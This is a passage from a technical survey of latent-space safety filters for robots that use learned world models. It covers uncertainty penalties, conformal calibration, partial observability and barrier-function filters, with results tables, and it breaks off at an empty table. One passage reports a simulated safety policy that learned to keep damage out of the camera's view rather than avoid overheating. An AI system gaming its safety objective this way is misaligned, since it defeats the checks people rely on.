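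At γ = 0.9999, the factor is 9,999, so for values between −1 and 1 the limit is informative only when η is below about 0.0002. Most prediction errors do less harm than the limit allows, because they partly cancel out or concern actions that the safety policy wouldn't choose. But in the worst case, a model that looks accurate one step at a time can still produce a badly wrong safety value.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* describes a related result by Lutkus and colleagues (2025). They showed that a safety certificate computed in latent space holds for the real system if it keeps a distance from the unsafe set proportional to the error of the latent dynamics. Calculating that distance requires the system's true state, which a robot with only camera images doesn't have.

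### Why missing data can push the value either way

Nakamura and colleagues ran two tests that produced opposite errors. In the first, they trained a world model on recordings in which the simulated car only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter judged states unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. The car could in fact turn right, so these states were safe.

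The second test used the filter for the open bag of sweets. The filter's training data contained only red Skittles bags on a wooden table. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a recorded movement known to cause a spill and let the filter intervene. It prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags, and when a black cloth covered the table. With Classic and Peanut M&Ms, the sweets fell out. With Classic M&Ms, the filter began to override the movement before the spill, but too late to prevent it.

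M&M bags are stiffer than Skittles bags and feel more like paper. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network gives all the bags similar features, while the transition model has learned only how a Skittles bag moves. The filter would then evaluate an M&M bag as if it were a Skittles bag. These demonstrations don't measure failure rates, but they suggest that a change in appearance can matter less than a change in physical behaviour that the camera barely shows.

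The safety value depends on the best outcome the model predicts, so it is too low when the recordings lack a way of escaping and too high when they lack a way of failing. A network produces a prediction even where it has no data, and that prediction often resembles something in the recordings. Seo and colleagues show this with a car that had never entered one of two forbidden regions during training. When the imagined car drove into that region, it jumped to a safe place elsewhere in the picture.

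*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) calls plausible outputs that don't match reality *hallucinations*. Hallucinations can start in the encoder, the dynamics or the decoder that turns latent states back into images, and later stages can amplify an early error. A latent safety filter doesn't need the decoder, so decoder errors mislead only people who view the decoded images.

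Training tends to favour optimistic mistakes because a state looks unsafe only if every action looks bad, so overrating a single action is enough to make the state look safe.

### Adding unfamiliar situations to the failure set

UNISafe, a method by Seo and colleagues, deals with these mistakes by counting a prediction as a failure if the recordings give the model too little basis for it. It then trains the critic as usual, so the critic also learns low values for states from which the robot can't avoid an unfamiliar situation.

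UNISafe penalises only *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance or hidden details, such as where the sweets are inside a bag, and more recordings wouldn't remove it. If UNISafe penalised this too, it would treat every naturally unpredictable movement as dangerous.

To measure it, Seo and colleagues freeze the world model and train a group of small networks, called an *ensemble*, to predict the next latent state. They use five networks for the robot arm and ten for the car. Each starts from different random weights and outputs a Gaussian distribution. The networks learn similar distributions where there are many recordings, but nothing makes them agree where there are none. The uncertainty of a transition is

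u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

where H(p) = −log ∫ p(z)² dz measures how spread out a distribution is. If the five networks output the same distribution, u is zero, however wide that distribution is. If they output equally wide distributions that don't overlap at all, u is ln 5, or about 1.6.

The measure depends on the current latent state and the action because the predicted state can look familiar even when the prediction is wrong, as when the imagined car jumps to a safe place. In a test where the training data contained no failures, the critic judged 44% of unsafe states safe with a detector that scored only the predicted latent state, compared with 5% with the ensemble.

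Seo and colleagues set ε, the threshold for u, using recordings kept out of training. For each recording, they find the value of u that 95% of its transitions stay below. They then sort these values and, if there are 100 recordings, set ε to the 96th lowest. This is a form of *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out data to set thresholds with a statistical guarantee. For a new recording from the same source, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its transitions will fall below ε. The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar transitions will exceed ε, because there are no examples of those to calibrate on.

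The new margin is

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. With ε = 1 and κ = 1, a scene that the classifier scores at +0.9 gets a margin of −0.4 if the transition leading to it has an uncertainty of 1.4. The minimum over time preserves this penalty even if the imagined car then lands in a safe place.

When the robot is running, the filter overrides the task policy if the proposed action has an uncertainty above ε or leads to a state whose value is too low. If the safety policy's action is also too uncertain, the robot stops and asks for human help. In the Jenga task, changing the colour of the target block didn't make the robot stop, but drastically changing the scene did.

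### How well UNISafe works

Seo and colleagues first tested the method on the simulated car with 1,000 expert recordings that never entered the unsafe set. They added varying numbers of recordings with random steering, some of which ended in a crash. The table gives the critic's *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states it judges correctly (guessing would score 0.5).

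| Random recordings added | Latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

UNISafe helps most when failures are rare in the data and makes no difference once there are enough of them. With 50 random recordings, it cut the share of unsafe states judged safe from 30% to 5%. Its safety policy avoided the obstacle from 82% of 181 difficult starting positions, compared with 63% for the ordinary latent filter. But it did slightly worse (97% against 98%) over all of the roughly 10,000 starting positions from which the car could stay safe.

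In the car test, UNISafe also used information that a real robot wouldn't have. A car that avoids the obstacle may leave the area covered by the recordings, and every prediction outside that area is uncertain. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the penalty there, since successful avoidance would otherwise have been penalized.

The experiments on the three-block task used two task policies, one trained with DreamerV3 and one diffusion policy. The harder version varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks. Each cell gives the percentages of runs that succeeded, failed or remained unfinished.

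| Task policy | No filter | Latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 58 / 41 / 1 | 68 / 30 / 1 | 72 / 20 / 8 |
| Diffusion policy | 52 / 44 / 4 | 42 / 51 / 7 | 57 / 15 / 28 |
| DreamerV3, harder version | 48 / 52 / 0 | 51 / 49 / 0 | 64 / 22 / 14 |
| Diffusion policy, harder version | 17 / 58 / 25 | 18 / 62 / 20 | 38 / 31 / 31 |

UNISafe had the fewest failures and the most successes in every row. The diffusion policy failed more often with the ordinary latent filter than with no filter, so a filter based on wrong predictions can be worse than none.

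Seo and colleagues also tried subtracting the uncertainty from a task policy's reward, without a filter. That policy failed in 63% of runs on the ordinary version of the task. Adding UNISafe reduced the failure rate to 26%, though a third of the runs then remained unfinished.

On the real robot, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recordings in which the Jenga tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed again in 82% of the replays with the ordinary latent filter and in 8% with UNISafe, even though the ordinary filter had the stricter value threshold. Because every recording was of a failure, the replays don't show how often UNISafe would interrupt a careful pull.

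### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

Disagreement between networks reveals an error only if the networks make different errors. *When World Models Lie* tests this with a simulated car that crosses a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe's uncertainty score barely changed when the car entered the patch, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. All the networks had learned from recordings without the patch, so they made the same wrong prediction.

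Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a related problem in longer rollouts. They trained RSSMs on four simulated control tasks and compared 50-step imagined rollouts with the simulator's results for the same actions. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, the ensemble's disagreement started high but soon fell to its normal level, while the errors in the predicted body positions remained. Plots of the latent states suggest that the rollouts drifted back towards familiar situations, although Berger and colleagues call this evidence qualitative. The imagined rollouts also overestimated rewards.

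This drift should do limited harm to UNISafe when the first unfamiliar step already exceeds the threshold, because the minimum preserves that step's penalty. Rollouts that start from a familiar state are harder to handle. Berger and colleagues found that errors grew in these rollouts too, while disagreement stayed low throughout, so UNISafe would not penalise them. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the situation counts as familiar.

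### Checking predictions against observations

A robot can also find out that its model is wrong by waiting one step and looking. The method in *When World Models Lie* leaves the trained critic unchanged and does the following at every step:

1. It encodes the new observation and measures the distance between the result and the latent state that the model had predicted.
2. It uses the errors so far to choose a radius that should cover about 80% of them.
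3. It predicts the next latent state for the task policy's action, and searches within the radius around that prediction for the latent state with the lowest safety value.
4. If the lowest value is at or below the threshold, the safety policy takes over.

Suppose the value is 0.5 at the predicted state and falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 0.5, the pessimistic value is 0.4. If larger errors increase the radius to 2, the pessimistic value drops to 0.1. This is below the threshold of 0.15 used in the paper's simulations, so the filter intervenes.

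*Adaptive conformal inference* adjusts the radius. The method tries to cover a certain share of past errors. It raises that share by four percentage points whenever an error exceeds the radius and lowers it by one point otherwise. These changes balance when one error in five exceeds the radius. Calibration recordings set an upper limit on the radius to keep the search away from latent states that correspond to nothing real. Each run starts at this limit because there are no errors to go by yet.

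On the slippery patch, the prediction error rose as soon as the car sped up. The radius grew, the pessimistic value fell, and the safety policy steered the car away in time. The car crashed with the ordinary latent filter, and also with a method that adjusts the filter's threshold at run time by checking the critic against its own training target.

The paper proves a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius, but it is loose. With the simulation settings and a run of T steps, there is at least a 95% chance that the share of such steps is no more than

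0.3 + 17/T

For 100 steps, that is 47%. On the real robot, the settings give 0.45 + 17/T, which holds with a probability of only 75%. The theorem also concerns prediction errors, not failures. It assumes that new runs resemble the calibration recordings, which may no longer be true once the filter starts making recovery movements.

The hardware test had a robot arm throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. It ran each of four filters on 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. Under ordinary conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failed throws. When the arm jerked the tomato out, only UNISafe and the new method still rescued many. When the world model received images ten steps old (about two thirds of a second), the best of the other filters rescued half as many throws as the new method.

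Because of the search, the new method took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but the robot's control rate allowed 67. A more basic limitation is that the method can react only after a prediction has gone wrong. If the first bad prediction is the one in which the tomato leaves the dustpan, the correction comes too late. The comparison also cannot reveal a danger that the latent state leaves out.

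### What caution costs

UNISafe's lower failure rates came with more interventions. With the DreamerV3 policy in the three-block task, it overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary latent filter. When Seo and colleagues replaced UNISafe's uncertainty measure with one that doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, failures fell slightly, from 20% to 18%, but unfinished runs rose from 8% to 28%.

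*When World Models Lie* reports a similar drawback in a different task, in which a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the experimenters changed the model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished. It kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar, so the safety policy took over repeatedly until the robot stalled. The paper's own method had the highest success rate in these conditions, although its unfinished runs also increased. The safety policy pulled the arm back to a recoverable position, but the task policy had never learned to resume from there.

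The paper argues that an unfinished task is less serious than a failure, because the robot can try again. That is reasonable for a robot arm working near a vase, but less so for a car on a motorway, where stopping can itself be dangerous.

Another way to limit the cost is to prepare for bad outcomes only if they are plausible. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, train an extra network that shifts the model's predictions so as to lower the safety value. The critic learns from

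V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of min over plausible predictions of E[V(z′)] }

with the usual discounting. This is the latent version of planning against a worst-case disturbance. Two calibrated limits define what is plausible. The shifted prediction must stay close to the original one, and it must lead to latent states that resemble the training data. UNISafe counts unfamiliar predictions as failures, whereas this method, called LUCID, keeps them out of the imagined worst case.

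Seo and Bajcsy tested these limits on simulated cars with known worst-case safety values. The steering randomly reversed in one version, and the car was pushed off course in the other. Each cell gives the result with reversed steering, then with pushes.

| Predictions considered | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the model's predictions | 13.0% / 33.7% | 0.6% / 0.0% |
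| LUCID | 4.6% / 6.6% | 3.7% / 2.3% |
| LUCID, half the allowed shift | 13.6% / 27.1% | 1.1% / 0.1% |
| LUCID, twice the allowed shift | 2.2% / 0.7% | 12.6% / 73.3% |
| LUCID, unfamiliar states allowed | 0.1% / 0.0% | 38.1% / 75.9% |

In the version with pushes, doubling the allowed shift made the filter reject nearly three quarters of the safe states. The benefit of planning for the worst case therefore depends heavily on how well that shift is calibrated.

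LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13% on a real arm that had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. In a simulated task, an arm had to tip one block off another while the block's weight and friction varied. With a DreamerV3 task policy, LUCID cut failures from 54% to 19% and raised successes from 44% to 73%. When Seo and Bajcsy removed the limit on unfamiliar states, the arm never completed the task, and 43% of the runs ended in failure.

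## What if the latent state leaves out what safety depends on?

If a safe situation and an unsafe one have the same latent state, the safety value function has to give both the same value, so it will be wrong about one of them however long it trains. The robot's observations may lack the information that distinguishes the two situations, or the encoder may have dropped it. In the first case, the robot can use extra sensors during training to learn how to respond to a danger it can't see, but not exactly when to respond. In the second, a separate encoder trained on safety labels can recover much of what was dropped.

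### Two situations, one latent state

Suppose a robot holds an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice, and is about to tilt it. The true safety value of tilting is +1 for the empty bottle and −1 for the full one. The camera images are the same in both cases, so the latent state is too, and the critic must give both the same value. Any threshold therefore makes the safety filter wrong in one of the two cases. If the value is above the threshold, the filter lets the robot tilt the bottle and spill the rice when it is full (a false safe). If the value is below, the filter stops the robot from tilting the bottle even when it is empty (a false unsafe).

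The critic averages over full and empty bottles, just as it does over chance outcomes, so the mix in the recordings determines which mistake the robot makes. If most of the recorded bottles were empty, a filter that intervenes at zero lets every full bottle spill, and if most were full, it blocks every empty one. More recordings of the same kind would only make the average more precise, and an ensemble wouldn't detect the problem because its networks would agree.

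A margin classifier can hide the problem completely. Suppose one kind of image makes up 2% of the safe observations and 1% of the failures. For a score ℓ between −δ and δ, these images add

0.02 (δ − ℓ) + 0.01 (δ + ℓ)

to the hinge loss. This falls as ℓ rises, so the classifier gives them the full score of +δ, as if they were unmistakably safe.

Memory can help, but only if the robot's past observations differ between situations that look the same now. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) describes a robot whose altitude sensor has a hidden bias of either +1 or −1, so one reading can fit two altitudes. A controller that tracks every state consistent with its past observations may be able to rule out one of them. Similarly, a robot that watched someone fill the bottle could remember that it is full.

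### A pan that overheats out of sight

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests this problem on a real robot arm, which holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must keep the wax from getting hotter than 72°C. An infrared camera shows the temperature, but an ordinary camera shows at most that some of the wax has melted. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 trajectories of a person lifting the pan by remote control and labelled the failures from the infrared images.

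They measure the missing information with *mutual information*, the amount by which seeing an image X reduces the uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty before seeing the image, and H(Y | X) is what remains afterwards. To estimate H(Y | X), they train a linear classifier on the encoder's output and measure how much probability it gives to the correct labels of new images. Subtracting this estimate from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the information about safety, since a better classifier might extract more. Dividing that bound by H(Y) gives a score between 0, if the image reveals nothing about safety, and 1, if it fully determines the safety label.

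The ordinary camera had an information score of 0.22, the infrared camera 0.80 and the two together 0.85. The gap looks much smaller when measured by accuracy, which was 87% for the ordinary camera and 97% for the infrared one. For example, if a tenth of the images are failures, a classifier that gives every image a 10% chance of failure can call them all safe and be right 90% of the time, but its information score is zero. The reported scores come from little data, since only 40 recordings were available for this test and a tenth of them were used for evaluation.

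In a simulated version, a vehicle starts on a hot patch and has to leave before it overheats, but the ordinary camera shows the damage only after the vehicle has left. The safety policy drove off the patch in time when it had infrared images as well, but stopped the vehicle there when it had only ordinary images. In the latent space for ordinary images, only leaving can lead to a visible failure, so the policy had learned to keep the damage out of view instead of avoiding the heat.

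### Using the infrared camera only in training

Kim and colleagues also trained a world model that receives only ordinary images but has to reconstruct the infrared ones too. Training on the reconstruction error pushes the encoder and the transition model to use anything in the images and past actions that is related to temperature. The robot doesn't need an infrared camera after training.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023) provide some theory for this approach in *Informed POMDP*. They prove that a summary of past observations, updated step by step, is enough for choosing the best actions if it keeps all the information they contain about the next reward and the next extra reading. Their theorem concerns sums of rewards, not safety values. When they added extra training information to Dreamer, it learned faster in many environments but did worse in some, possibly because the extra readings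 can include details that are hard to predict and irrelevant to the task. *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also trains a second world model and an exploration policy with the extra sensors, which takes considerably more computing.

In the wax test, the task policy held the pan on the hotplate, and each filter had 20 trials. The F1 score measures how well the world model predicted safety over 16 imagined steps. The temperatures are approximate conversions from the reported infrared brightness, assuming brightness rises linearly with temperature over the camera's range of 57 to 77°C.

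| Images in training | Images at run time | F1 score | Pan lifted | Temperature when the filter took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.899 | 15% | 69 ± 6°C |
| Ordinary and infrared | Ordinary and infrared | 0.986 | 100% | 71 ± 1.5°C |
| Ordinary and infrared | Ordinary | 0.943 | 100% | 67 ± 4°C |

Without infrared images, the filter took over, but its safety policy left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of the 20 trials. One likely reason is that its world model wrongly predicted overheating when the pan was lifted. Infrared images in training corrected the response even though the new encoder's information score was only 0.15, so a low score doesn't mean that a filter will respond badly. The temperature still wasn't visible, and the filter took over earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the one with an infrared camera.

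The test also favours cautious filters. The pan always had to come off the hotplate eventually, so a filter that always lifted it immediately would also have scored 100%.

### A failure that the camera sees too late

In Kim and colleagues' second experiment, the bottle example, the robot tilts an opaque bottle, and spilling more than five grains of rice counts as a failure. The ordinary camera has an information score of 0.96 because it clearly shows a spill once it has happened. But it doesn't show whether the bottle is full, so the world model can't predict the spill. The model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

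Instead of a safety value, this filter uses the highest failure probability over a short planned movement. Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to set its threshold so that it would let through about 12% of the movements that cause a spill. The threshold was a 2% predicted chance of a spill for the camera model and 24% for the model with touch. Each filter then had 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one. Both allowed 14% of the full bottles to spill. With the empty bottle, the touch model allowed 60% of the pours and the camera model 18%. Calibration made the camera model about as safe as the touch model by making it block most of the harmless pours.

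### When the encoder drops what the camera sees

Some world models learn only to predict their own next latent state. Such a model can leave out part of the state without raising its training loss, provided that it can predict the rest without that part. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a model can reach its lowest possible training loss while the encoder discards every unstable part of the state, meaning the parts in which small errors don't die out by themselves. For example, if one variable tends to settle, another tends to grow, and the first doesn't depend on the second, an encoder can keep only the first and still allow perfect predictions. Training usually includes a term that keeps the latent states spread out, but the first variable alone can satisfy it.

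Their remedy is to train a second network to infer, from the latent states at the start and end of a short stretch, which actions the robot took in between. In linear systems, if the network can do this perfectly, the encoder must have kept everything that the actions can influence within that stretch. But this doesn't ensure that the encoder keeps information about things the robot can't move.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* uses this world model in its maze, where a ball has to avoid the walls and a block whose position changes between episodes. The encoder receives the ball's position and velocity and two consecutive camera images, which show the block. To test whether the latent state keeps the block's position, the experimenters made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous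 in the other.

The latent states in each pair were almost identical. A filter built on them blocked the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116. It therefore made one mistake per pair, giving 484 false unsafe and 116 false safe classifications.

### Measuring the overlap

Two recorded latent states are rarely identical, so the paper groups similar latent states and actions into *cells*. It defines *overlap* as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous action.

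Suppose one cell contains 90 safe actions, a second contains 10 safe actions and one hazard, and a third contains 20 hazards. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the second and third cells to avoid every recorded hazard, so it also refuses 10 of the 100 safe actions. The overlap is this 10%, the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while avoiding every recorded hazard.

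The overlap depends on the size of the cells. The paper uses 900 cells for 96,000 recorded actions, or about 107 per cell. Even if only 1% of the actions in a cell were hazardous, a group of 107 would have a 66% chance of including at least one hazard. A high overlap therefore doesn't mean that safe and hazardous actions are thoroughly mixed, and comparisons make sense only between latent states divided into the same number of cells. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a cell, so the overlap doesn't limit its performance.

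For trained classifiers, the paper uses conformal prediction to limit missed hazards. It takes one hazardous action from each of 598 calibration episodes, ranks them by the classifier's danger rating, and sets the threshold at the 11th lowest rating. If a new hazard comes from the same source, its rating is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold and the filter accepts it is therefore 11/599, or just under 2%.

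This bound holds even for a useless latent state, though the filter then refuses more safe actions to meet it. It limits only the average miss rate over all hazards. The filter that couldn't detect the block accepted 1.8% of all hazards, as intended, but 15.3% of those caused by the block. The bound applies to one action at a time, so a run with ten hazardous proposals could have up to a 20% chance of a miss. The calibration hazards came from random pushes, and a planner may propose different ones.

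### Where to use the safety labels

The paper tests three ways of using the labels: on top of a frozen world model, in the world model's training loss, or in a separate encoder for the filter. All three filters are calibrated to miss 2% of hazards.

| | Frozen world model | Labels in the world-model loss | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
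| Hazards caused by the block, accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Runs ending at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of the runs ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The separate encoder prevented most of these collisions without reducing the share of goals reached. It allowed more wall collisions than the other two designs, but those designs stopped the ball before it reached a goal in more than 60% of the runs.

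The refusals evidently depend on how easily a classifier can use the information it gets, as well as on the information itself. When given the exact positions of the ball and the block, the same small classifier refused 26% of the safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder. The scene pairs are better evidence about the block because it is the only difference between the two scenes.

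The weak result for putting labels in the world-model loss comes from one training run with one label weight, so a larger weight might have kept the block in the latent state. The separate encoder has no transition model, which is a disadvantage for safety value functions. These filters only had to judge whether the ball could brake safely after one action, but training a critic on imagined rollouts would also require a model that predicts the new encoder's latent states.

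Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, had the same problem. When they let the safety critic's training change the vision network, their world model no longer matched the latent states. This training reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons across three simulated tasks. But in one driving task the success rate fell for five of the six networks, so some of the improvement came from greater caution. They also found that the vision network that gave the best failure classifier didn't always give the best filter.

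### What a guarantee about the latent system proves

A proof that the latent state will stay safe applies to the real system only under extra conditions. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows for errors in the latent dynamics, but its guarantee covers only latent states that cannot represent an unsafe situation, so it covers none if every latent state could represent one.

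Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show that a latent state can hide a safety failure even when the latent model is perfect. They simulate a pole balancing on a cart, with an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it is changing. Safety depends on the cart's position, which must stay within 2 m of the centre of its track. In one run the cart starts at rest in the centre, and in another it starts 1.5 m away and already moving. The latent states and the controller's actions are identical in the two runs, but the carts leave opposite ends of the track, one after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8. No monitor that uses only latent states and actions can distinguish the runs. Comparing predictions with new observations doesn't help either, because the encoder removes the difference from both.

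A guarantee is still possible if the hidden part of the state can do only limited damage. Mootz and colleagues call the largest possible drop in true safety among situations with the same latent state the *fiber defect*, D. If the latent safety score is correct for a chosen reference situation, then

true safety ≥ latent safety score − D

In one of their examples, the hidden variable never exceeds 0.8, and each unit of it reduces safety by 0.5, so D is 0.4. A latent score of 0.5 then guarantees a true safety of at least 0.1. Errors in the latent model require a second margin in addition to D. If the hidden variable can grow without limit and safety falls with it, D is infinite and no margin is large enough.

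Prediction error is a poor guide to the size of D. Mootz and colleagues trained 30 pairs of small encoders for the cart and pole, and required one encoder in each pair to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. This requirement lowered the median estimate of D from 0.80 to 0.03, although the average prediction error was slightly higher. The estimated margins left room for a guarantee with 29 of the 30 encoders trained this way, but with none of the 29 ordinary ones that passed a basic check. All 59 kept the cart on the track in the tests, so the two groups differed only in what could be proved about them.

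Uncertainty about the current state is a separate problem, which a filter can reduce by checking every state that fits its measurements. In *From Points to Sets* (2026), a quadrotor carrying a suspended load passed through a gate without a collision in five out of five attempts with this check, and in one out of five when the filter checked only one estimate. As Mootz and colleagues point out, better measurements don't separate states that the encoder merges. Their estimates of D require the system's true state. Measuring the overlap requires only labelled recordings, but the result describes those recordings and guarantees nothing about new situations.

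## How accurate must the value be for the way it is used?

A safety filter that only switches between two policies needs the safety value to have the right sign near the edge of the safe set. A filter that corrects actions gradually also needs the value to change smoothly with the action. If the user can change what counts as a failure, the value has to be right for many failure sets. When the value is wrong, a filter can adjust its threshold while the robot runs. This method's guarantee limits only the long-run error rate, so the robot can still fail at any step.

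### Switching between two policies

The filter that Nakamura and colleagues used for the blocks and the bag of sweets lets the task policy act if the predicted next latent state has a value above a threshold, ε, and otherwise hands over to the safety policy. With an exact value, ε could be zero, and the filter would let the task policy act whether a robot far from danger had a value of 0.1 or 0.9. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 on the real robot, slightly below their threshold for the blocks, and explain that practitioners choose a positive threshold to allow for numerical errors and delays. A positive threshold makes the filter hand over earlier, and it makes the size of the value matter as well as its sign.

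It also matters which state the filter checks. Suppose the car from the first section is 12 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and the filter acts once a second. The car's value is +2, so a filter that checks only the current state lets the driver coast. One second later the car is 2 m from the wall with a value of −8, and it can no longer stop in time. A filter that checks the next state computes the −8 a second earlier and brakes while the car can still stop.

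Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, measured the harm this delay can cause. A simulated car drove past four round obstacles at 0.3 m/s, and the filter checked the sign of its current value. The value came from a grid solver, and the filter knew the car's exact state and dynamics, but at most 11 of 100 runs were free of collisions. Borquez then enlarged the unsafe set to include every state from which the car could enter it within one time step, assuming the worst possible steering and disturbance. With a step of 0.2 seconds, this moves the boundary outwards by at most 6.6 cm.

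| Time step | Safe runs, original boundary | Safe runs, enlarged boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 |

The enlarged boundary doesn't prevent every collision because the solver assumes that the safety policy can change its steering continuously, while in the simulation it had to hold each action for a full step. Borquez suggests that longer steps did better because they enlarge the boundary more and the task policy rarely behaves as badly as the calculation assumes. A value learned with the discrete-time safety Bellman equation already accounts for the step length, if the robot acts at the rate used in training.

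Switching has another drawback that a more accurate value wouldn't remove. The filter does nothing until the last moment, then hands full control to a policy that ignores the task. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared a switching filter with one that changed the driver's steering and pedal inputs as little as possible, using 83 participants in a realistic racing simulator. Drivers felt more in control with the second filter and found it more comfortable and satisfying, and it kept them at least as safe.

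### Correcting the action gradually

The second filter relies on a *control barrier function*, B, which is positive only in states that are not failures. In each state, at least one action must satisfy the barrier condition

B(next state) ≥ α B(current state)

where α is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The filter then picks the action closest to the task policy's among those that meet the condition. At α = 0, B only has to stay non-negative. At α = 0.9, it can lose at most a tenth of its value per step, so the filter starts to intervene much earlier.

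The exact safety value meets this condition throughout the safe set, because under the safety policy it never falls from one step to the next. Suppose the car is 22 m from the wall at 10 m/s, so its value is 12, and the driver wants to coast. A switching filter that checks the next state allows this, since the value will still be +2 after one second, but the filter then has to brake at the full 5 m/s². With α = 0.5, the value may fall only to 6 in the first second, so the barrier filter brakes at 1.7 m/s² in that second and at 2.8 m/s² in the next.

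This works because the car's value falls steadily as the danger grows. If the margin were +1 in front of the wall and −1 beyond it, every safe state would have a value of +1. The barrier condition would then allow any action that leads to another safe state, for any α, and the filter would again do nothing at 22 m. A classifier margin comes close to this because its scores *saturate*, staying near the maximum for almost all safe states.

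Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove a limit on how steep the value can be. If L is the largest slope of the margin and F is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states, the slope of the discounted value is at most

L × max{ 1, (1−γ) / (1−γF) }

provided that γF is less than 1. At γ = 0.995 and F = 1.004, for example, the value can be about five times as steep as the margin. The proof shows that a gentle margin is enough for a gentle value under these conditions, but it doesn't show that a steep margin always gives a steep value. At this γ, it also requires F to be below about 1.005. When objects touch or tip over, a tiny difference in position can grow much faster than that, and Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may then be weak.

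LatentCBF combines the two training changes described earlier: a loss that spreads the margin's change evenly between safe and failed examples, and imagined rollouts that follow the task policy half of the time. The second change makes the filter less general. A switching filter can guard any policy without retraining, but LatentCBF trains its critic on the actions of one task policy, which must exist beforehand.

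On the robot, LatentCBF uses the condition

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α [ Q(z, safest action) − ε ]

It samples candidate actions from a mixture of the two policies, discards those that break the condition, and carries out the one most similar to the task policy's action. If none is left, the safety policy takes over. The critic can score 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds. By contrast, predicting the next latent state for each candidate took 41 milliseconds for 10 candidates, and 50 exceeded the graphics card's memory.

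Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues first tested the smoother margin on a simulated car with two obstacles. On average, the largest jump in the margin between consecutive steps fell from 1.2 to 0.17, with no loss of accuracy. The next table shows the share of 100 runs without a collision and the average size of the filter's corrections, in radians per second. Without a filter, only 41% of runs were safe.

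| Filter | Margin | Safe runs | Average correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Classifier | 97% | 1.5 |
| Barrier | Classifier | 97% | 1.3 |
| Switching | Smooth | 100% | 2.0 |
| Barrier | Smooth | 100% | 1.1 |

With the smooth margin, the barrier filter's corrections were on average 45% smaller than the switching filter's. But the smooth margin had made the switching filter's corrections larger, and compared with switching on a classifier margin, the barrier filter's were only 27% smaller. The average also covers only the steps at which a filter changed the action, so it doesn't show how often each filter intervened. The effect of α supports the saturation explanation. Raising α from 0.7 to 0.95 did not change the average correction with the classifier margin, but reduced it from 1.3 to 1.1 with the smooth margin.

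The main test used a real robot arm and the open bag of sweets. The task policy had learned from both safe and unsafe grasps, and the experimenters chose three starting positions that led to unsafe grasps, safe grasps or a mixture. Each filter had 20 trials from each position. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot spilled sweets, stalled without lifting the bag, or lifted it safely.

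| Filter | Unsafe start | Safe start | Mixed start | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
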